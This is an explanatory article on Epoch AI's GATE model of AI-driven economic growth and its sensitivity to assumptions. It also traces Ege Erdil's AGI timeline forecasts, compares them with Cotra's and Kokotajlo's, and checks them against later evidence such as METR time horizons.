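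To get there, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of gross world product. That is more than a hundred times the simulation's starting point, an estimated $200 billion a year of spending on AI computing. Potlogea and Ho explain the jump by the value of automating work sooner. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so a planner who is certain that AI will eventually do their work would find it worth an enormous sum to bring that date forward.

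Nobody invested close to that amount in 2025 or 2026. Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI announced in January 2025, had a commitment of $500 billion, 2% of what the planner spends in the first year. Growth has not followed the default path either. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* described the economic effects of AI as still "muted", and Carollo and colleagues found only a small effect on American productivity. The 23% figure is for 2027, so it cannot yet be checked against statistics, but it depends on two years of investment that did not take place.

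Epoch AI had warned users in its documentation that investment near the start of a run can differ greatly from real investment, because the planner immediately does what is best for the household. It calls the results "conditional forecasts" that follow from the chosen assumptions, not its own predictions.

### What happens when the assumptions change

According to Epoch AI, the settings that matter most are the two compute thresholds and the returns to research on hardware and software. All are very uncertain. The requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP for full automation comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who reasoned from the computation performed by the human brain and by evolution. GATE allows any value from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP for this requirement. Erdil discussed this kind of evidence when he presented GATE in *How Close Are We to AGI?* (2025), a podcast episode from the Future of Life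 Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology.

Benzell found that an upper threshold of 10^41 FLOP moves full automation into the second half of the century, but world growth still reached 10% in 2030 with the most pessimistic settings the website accepted. This is partly because users set the lower threshold by choosing the range over which automation happens, as a percentage of the distance between today's largest training run and full automation (55% by default). Raising the upper threshold by 4.5 orders of magnitude therefore raises the lower one by only about two, and AI starts to automate work long before it can do everything. When Fradkin reduced the percentage from 55% to 40%, which raises the lower threshold to about 10^32.2 FLOP, the growth surge came in 2028 instead of 2027.

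A lower requirement has the opposite effect. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that GATE uses the same method as an earlier model by Tom Davidson to set its requirement. In *Takeoff speeds update*, a user of Davidson's model cut the requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32 FLOP, because AI could already do perhaps 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. The user also raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year. With both changes, full automation arrived around 2030 in the model, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

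The published settings for software research conflict. The GATE paper sets λ at 0.14 and φ at 0.32, so the return on spending, λ/φ, is about 0.44. The documentation gives the same λ but a return of 1.25, the figure from Erdil's earlier work on research effort. Without the ceiling, a permanent doubling of spending would eventually raise software efficiency by 35% with the first value and by 138% with the second.

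The elasticity of substitution is easier to test, because its main effect follows from the production equation. If AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 30%, digital workers are practically unlimited on those tasks, and ordinary capital stays the same, output rises by the following amounts.

| ρ | Elasticity | Rise if workers move to other tasks | Rise if workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (GATE's default) | 0.61 | 51% | 29% |
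| −2.33 (Jones and Tonetti's value) | 0.30 | 26% | 7% |
| −5 (GATE's lowest value) | 0.17 | 22% | 3% |

These are upper limits for one step in automation, not full simulations, but they explain why much tighter bottlenecks usually failed to prevent a large acceleration, a result that surprised Potlogea and Ho. GATE assumes by default that workers whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks, anywhere in the world. That keeps the gain above 20% even at the lowest elasticity, so a test that changes only the elasticity understates the importance of bottlenecks.

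The website has optional settings that make the simulation more conservative. One reduces the benefit that investors expect from research, since competitors can copy it. Another makes the planner unsure how much AI will be able to do, and a third keeps workers in their original tasks. Potlogea and Ho switched on all three and had the planner assign equal odds to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and reaching 100%. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive at around full automation. The first two settings reduced initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level.

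This test is weaker than it looks because full automation always arrives in the simulation, even though the planner doubts that it will. GATE simulates the highest level of automation that the planner considers possible. The result shows that cautious investors delay the boom, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if their doubts were correct. However, Epoch AI reports similar growth before full automation when users cap automation at a high enough share.

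Training runs might also hit a practical limit before they reach full automation. Even with the largest possible bonus for longer computing and software at its ceiling, full automation takes a run of about 10^30 physical FLOP. *GATE* acknowledges a 2024 calculation by Erdil and a co-author that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP.

### Objections from economists and AI researchers

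The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and recommended publishing it. He thought it was the first economic model to treat improvements in software and in hardware differently. His main criticism was that the model holds ρ constant. An AI system that now does routine work for an experienced employee might later supervise or replace that employee, so AI could first raise the value of human work and then lower it. Golub suspected that many of the results would change if ρ varied over time or between industries. The GATE team accepted the point and left the change for later versions.

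Benzell objected to using a single ρ because it makes every pair of tasks equally hard to substitute for each other, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. He advised users to choose a low elasticity to account for the few indispensable tasks. He and Fradkin also saw no real evidence for the shape of the automation curve. They called it a sigmoid, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale with flat sections at both ends. Their criticism still applies to that shape, which the team chose for simplicity.

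The single planner is unrealistic too. Real AI companies duplicate each other's training runs, so Benzell suggested dividing the training compute by five to account for the leading laboratories. He added that this might delay automation by only about a year, because compute grows so fast. The omission of physical equipment is more serious. In GATE, a digital worker can perfectly replace a human one, even in mining or cleaning, without anyone having to build a robot. Benzell reckoned that AI could do perhaps a quarter of today's work without new machinery, and that growth above 20% in 2027 would require automating practically all of it. He and Fradkin put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand, both before and after studying the model. They still valued the model as a way for economists and AI researchers to see exactly where they disagree.

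*On Not Feeling the AGI* criticises GATE for omitting regulatory, legal and social obstacles, which matter most to anyone who wants to know what happens if AI does not take off quickly. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the opposite complaint in *Comments from Ryan*, arguing that the model in effect ignored AI that works faster or better than people, including AI that could speed up chip production. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the course he considered most likely.

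Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions are probably poor near and after full automation. Training in the model has little purpose except to automate more human tasks, so the planner stops training once no tasks are left. In reality, better AI might do valuable things that no person can. The solver also fails for some combinations of the model's more than forty parameters. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists.

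### The lessons Potlogea and Ho drew

After these tests, Potlogea and Ho concluded that large accelerations in growth happen more easily than they had expected, and that the world may be investing far too little in AI. The first conclusion has good support within the model, because growth surged under many different settings. The second has much weaker support, because the gap between $25 trillion and actual investment could mean either that investors are too cautious or that the model overestimates what they would gain. Potlogea and Ho listed possible reasons for the gap, including future regulation and the cost of robots, but said they could not tell which was responsible. They still thought the gap was some reason to invest more, to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

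They think the simulations make it hard to defend a probability below 1% that growth above 30% a year is possible this century, and equally hard to defend one above 99%. Erdil's personal forecast was far more cautious than the default run. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median date for American growth to exceed even 5% a year between 2055 and 2060.

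## Erdil's AGI timelines and how they have held up

In November 2023, Oliver Habryka invited the forecasters Erdil, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo to a three-hour written debate, which appeared on the forum LessWrong as *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues. Cotra's 2020 report had supplied GATE's compute requirement, and Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI. Each gave a median estimate of how long it would take to develop AI that could replace 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely, meaning they thought it was as likely as not to exist by then. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil also gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

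Kokotajlo and Cotra relied on compute-centric models, which predict AI's abilities mainly from effective compute. Erdil gave a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and find that such a model had captured most of what mattered. If a compute-centric model was basically right, he expected to agree with Cotra's figure of 13 years. That is close to the result of GATE's default run, which Erdil told the Future of Life Institute reaches full automation in 10 to 15 years.

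Erdil's own date was later because he put the other 50% on more compute not being enough. In that case he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he assumed the long waits one would expect for a technology that is possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build. His 40-year median still left a good chance of early success, because half of his probability was on a model with a median of about 13 years, and that half alone gives roughly a one-in-four chance of AGI within 13 years.

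Cotra thought he should rely more on compute. In her view, the people who had come closest to predicting when AI would get interesting had all relied on it, including the roboticist Hans Moravec. Erdil replied that, as far as he knew, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. If it happened in 2037, the wait would have been about twice as long as Moravec predicted. Erdil also doubted his own ability to judge such arguments. He thought it plausible that everyone was missing something important, even if any specific guess about what it was would probably be wrong.

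### Transfer and unforeseen delays

The most concrete disagreement was about transfer, which means applying what one has learned to something unfamiliar. Humans, for example, can run companies with brains that evolved among hunters on the savannah. Cotra agreed with Erdil that language models had nothing comparable and might not get it soon. But she thought developers could train AI directly for AI research, so that it would speed up the field without being good at much else. Erdil expected persistent gaps in its abilities to prevent AI from fully automating that research.

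Cotra proposed testing whether an AI trained on platform games and adventure games could play a first-person shooter, a kind of game it had never seen, decently after about an hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards Cotra's view.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how to adjust forecasts for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil would multiply a forecast to allow for unforeseen delays, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, not when they extend a measured trend such as Moore's law. His argument is fair for compute, which has a measured trend, but weaker for the step from compute to doing people's jobs, for which none of the three had a trend to extend.

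Kokotajlo then sketched a very fast scenario and asked how likely AGI by 2027 would seem after each step. He later said the scenario was a thought experiment and slightly faster than his median forecast.

| Step in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
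| Third quarter of 2024: a general assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model that plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Third quarter of 2025: agents that keep learning from customers' tasks and roughly double AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does practically all the AI research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
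| Third quarter of 2026: superintelligent AI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's figure jumped from 30% to 95% because he believed that an AI able to do all the work of a laboratory would already be AGI. When Cotra pointed out that people might still be managing the laboratory, Erdil said his figure would then be far below 95%. He did not expect AI to automate AI research without also being able to do the other work around it.

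### From 40 years to 20

By March 2025 Erdil had shortened his forecast. In an Epoch AI podcast, he and Barnett compared their timelines; Erdil's were the longest at the organisation and Barnett's perhaps the shortest. Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job in about 30 years, and economic growth above 5% for a couple of consecutive years in about 35 years. Barnett's median for the growth milestone was 10 to 15 years.

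Erdil admitted that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and about the revenue of leading AI companies. He gave revenue much more weight because it shows what customers think the systems are worth. He had expected growth to slow as the companies got larger, but OpenAI's revenue was roughly tripling every year. In a comment under the 2023 debate, he gave the same new figure of 30 years and explained that he had not revised his estimate further because progress on agency and on staying coherent through long tasks had been about as fast as he expected.

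Erdil revised the forecast again within weeks. In Patel's podcast interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, released on 17 April 2025, Erdil predicted that AI would be able to do "literally everything" people do remotely by around 2045, which was 20 years away rather than the 30 in the title. Besiroglu would shorten Erdil's forecasts by about a fifth. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), published on 26 April, again gave a median of about 20 years for full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance that it would happen within 10.

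Erdil does not explain in the essay why his median is ten years earlier than it was in March. His April definition, full automation, is at least as demanding as the March one, being able to replace 99% of remote jobs, so a looser definition is not the reason. The change may be partly due to his method. In March, he said he had no clear trend to extend and relied partly on how much computation evolution might have needed to produce human abilities. In April, he started from revenue. If a change of method can move the median by a decade, the median is only a rough guide.

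### The revenue forecast

Remote workers in the United States earn about $7.4 trillion a year in wages. From this, Erdil estimated a worldwide total of about $20 trillion, allowing for poorer countries having fewer remote jobs. He then estimated that the annual revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially. But since early 2023 Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries.

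Erdil chose a middle path, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom crash.

The date is very sensitive to that 30%. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, so the $20 trillion target is 200 times higher. If the first doubling takes a year and growth then slows by 30% per doubling, revenue reaches the target in about 33 years. With a 20% slowdown per doubling, it takes about 18 years. Erdil acknowledged that the exact figure matters, but argued that any reasonable slowdown makes the wait much longer than eight years.

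When Sharmake reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not how much work AI does. This is a serious problem for the method, because companies can buy chips for years in the hope of automation that comes late or never. The reader also argued against extending a trend without a theory of what drives it. Sharmake suggested that chip makers had kept AI compute growing by shifting capacity from other customers. He expected the trend to end between 2027 and 2033, after which AGI would become much less likely to arrive soon.

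Erdil also arrived at 20 years through a second calculation. He assumed that AI would at first need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaced. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, data centres in 2045 could perform about 10^26 FLOP per second, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips supplied about one two-thousandth of that brain estimate. The calculation shows when AI could do most of the world's work, but it depends on the same uncertain estimate of the brain as Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier growth calculations.

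### Why mathematics impressed Erdil less than revenue

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers are good at much of what people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, but bad at things that people do without thinking. The usual explanation is that evolution has been improving movement and perception for hundreds of millions of years, but has had hardly any time to improve mathematical ability.

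Erdil derived a rule of thumb from this. If people differ enormously at a task, evolution has probably not optimised humans for it, and AI should master it quickly. Chess programs needed about five orders of magnitude more compute and better software to progress from a middling club player to a world champion. Human brains differ little in size or energy use, and no bodily function varies 100,000-fold in efficiency between people. Chess skill must therefore be a by-product that evolution never refined. Erdil expected AI to have a harder time with tasks that nearly everyone does competently, such as handling objects or adapting a plan when something goes wrong, though he called the rule a tendency with exceptions.

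Erdil's evidence that AI lacked everyday competence came from models of early 2025. Anthropic's Claude could have told a player how to get out of a cave in *Pokémon Red*, but it got stuck there for days when it played the game itself. In another test, a password was in one of a numbered series of files, and an empty file meant that all lower-numbered files were empty too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but reasoning models still paid to open files at random. Barnett expected developers to solve this kind of problem within a few years, while Erdil thought it would take longer.

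Patel answered that long-term planning evolved recently, since it is much of what separates people from other animals. By Erdil's own rule, AI should then learn it quickly. Erdil replied that animals also pursue long-term goals, and that people owe much of their advantage to language and culture, which let them learn from each other. He said an AI with an animal's competences might already be close to AGI. His reply makes the rule harder to test, because the rule's prediction depends on which part of planning one considers old.

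Compute was another reason for caution. Over the previous decade, developers had increased training compute by about nine orders of magnitude, and AI had gained roughly three major abilities: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning in mathematics and code. Besiroglu estimated that three or four orders of magnitude were left before AI would take up a considerable share of world output. Erdil therefore expected perhaps one more ability as important as these by 2030, followed by slower progress.

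Barnett thought AI might lack only two or three abilities. Erdil distrusted such counts because new gaps had kept appearing as old ones closed. He still thought a breakthrough was more likely in the next five years than in any other five-year period, and gave AI about a 15% chance of matching the human brain by the end of the decade.

### The dispute over a software-only singularity

People who expect AGI within a few years often rely on a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more chips. In his essay, Erdil gives three reasons to doubt this. First, a researcher's job involves much more than writing code and interpreting results, so it should be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. Second, progress needs experiments and data as well as thinking. Third, many important innovations seem to work only with a lot of compute.

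He also gave a historical argument in the Future of Life Institute interview. If AI software had always improved threefold a year, it would have been about 5 × 10^16 times less efficient 35 years ago. Finding an algorithm as good as the human brain's would then have taken more computation than all of evolution, which he considered implausible. The fast progress must therefore have begun recently, at about the time developers started rapidly increasing compute. That timing suggests experiments drove the progress, though the two trends could have begun together without one causing the other.

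Patel pointed out that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so AI researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. He cited a survey by Kokotajlo in which AI researchers estimated that with a thirtieth of their compute they would still make about a third of their usual progress. Erdil replied that a single researcher with few chips benefits from discoveries made by others with many. Nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry has a thirtieth of its compute, so neither side has direct evidence.

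Erdil gave a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He called his arguments against such a singularity "not very strong", and said its chance would be about 50% if they failed. These figures imply that he thought his arguments were about 80% likely to be right, which is high given how he described them.

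He was also sceptical about how much a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would achieve. The Duke of Wellington reportedly said that Napoleon's leadership was worth 40,000 soldiers, but ten Napoleons in one army would not be worth 400,000. Erdil thinks most innovation comes from many people trying things throughout the economy, so he expects AI to speed it up mainly by doing ordinary work everywhere. He expects explosive growth to come late because he thinks it will follow broad automation, not help bring it about. *You Better Mechanize*, a long reply to Patel's interview, praised many of its points but strongly disagreed that AGI is relatively far off.

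### What has happened since 2023

In the 2023 debate, Erdil described a "median world", his view of a typical future. He expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students, in perhaps five years. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold standard in July 2025, less than two years after the debate. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which goes far beyond anything in his scenario.

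He also expected individual AI companies to have revenues of about $30 billion a year in ten years. OpenAI's revenue was about $4 billion in 2024, and Erdil expected $12 billion for 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, it would pass $30 billion seven years earlier than he had forecast. By then, Erdil had moved his date for revenue on this scale to 2028 or 2029.

His forecast for software work also looks too slow. He thought that the AI of 2030 might lose coherence over long chains of thought and fail to debug complex code, and that it would not do everything an AI engineer does. The usual measure of such abilities is the time horizon developed by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026),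 METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At the seven-month doubling time that Patel cited, the time horizon would have reached only about seven hours. METR now estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Before these results, Erdil had told Patel that METR's tasks were compact and had clear measures of success, while real research is vague and involves a lot of context. This objection still applies to the 27-hour result, which also comes from tasks with checkable answers. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so it is difficult to attribute the trend only to the use of easily scored tasks.

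Cotra substantially shortened her forecast earlier, for similar reasons. She had expected AI agents to take two to three years to master a set of tests she helped to fund, but by early 2025 they seemed likely to need half that time. However, she had also expected useful shopping and travel assistants by then, and those were late.

The other predictions in Erdil's median scenario are not yet due. He expected training runs of 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP between about 2028 and 2033, after which shortages would slow further growth. He also expected the AI industry of 2033 to resemble today's technology industry, valuable but not transformative. In March 2025 he guessed that AI would make output in 2030 about 5% higher than it would otherwise have been, roughly ten times the gain Acemoglu had forecast for a whole decade. That guess may have been too optimistic, given how small an effect Carollo and colleagues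 found in 2026.

Kokotajlo's scenario has predicted AI's abilities better than Erdil's, though the superintelligence it predicted for the third quarter of 2026 did not arrive. Looking back on the scenario a few years later, Kokotajlo judged that events had roughly reached its fourth step, some months late. At that step, Cotra would have put the probability of AGI by 2027 at 75%, and Erdil would have put it at 30%.

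These results count against Erdil's view of how quickly AI gains particular skills, but they are much less informative about his date for full automation. A median of 2045 allows for both an early breakthrough and a very long wait, and he described his original figure as the betting odds he would accept on intuition. Expert judgement of this kind can help identify which observations should change a forecast, but it can't establish that 20 years is more accurate than 15 or 30, because nobody has a record of predicting comparable events.

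The forecasters named some observations that would distinguish between their views. In 2025, Erdil said that further revenue growth would change his mind less than seeing AI competently play unfamiliar Pokémon games without a guide in its training data. Besiroglu wanted to see AI finish an arbitrary new computer game, or OpenAI earn about $500 billion a year.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also discussed betting on when AI assistants could do the engineering for most of Kokotajlo's machine-learning experiments. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who does not write code, so he would otherwise need engineers to build and run them. By his account, he thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably would not happen within fifteen. METR reports that models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so Kokotajlo is much closer to being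 right on this question.
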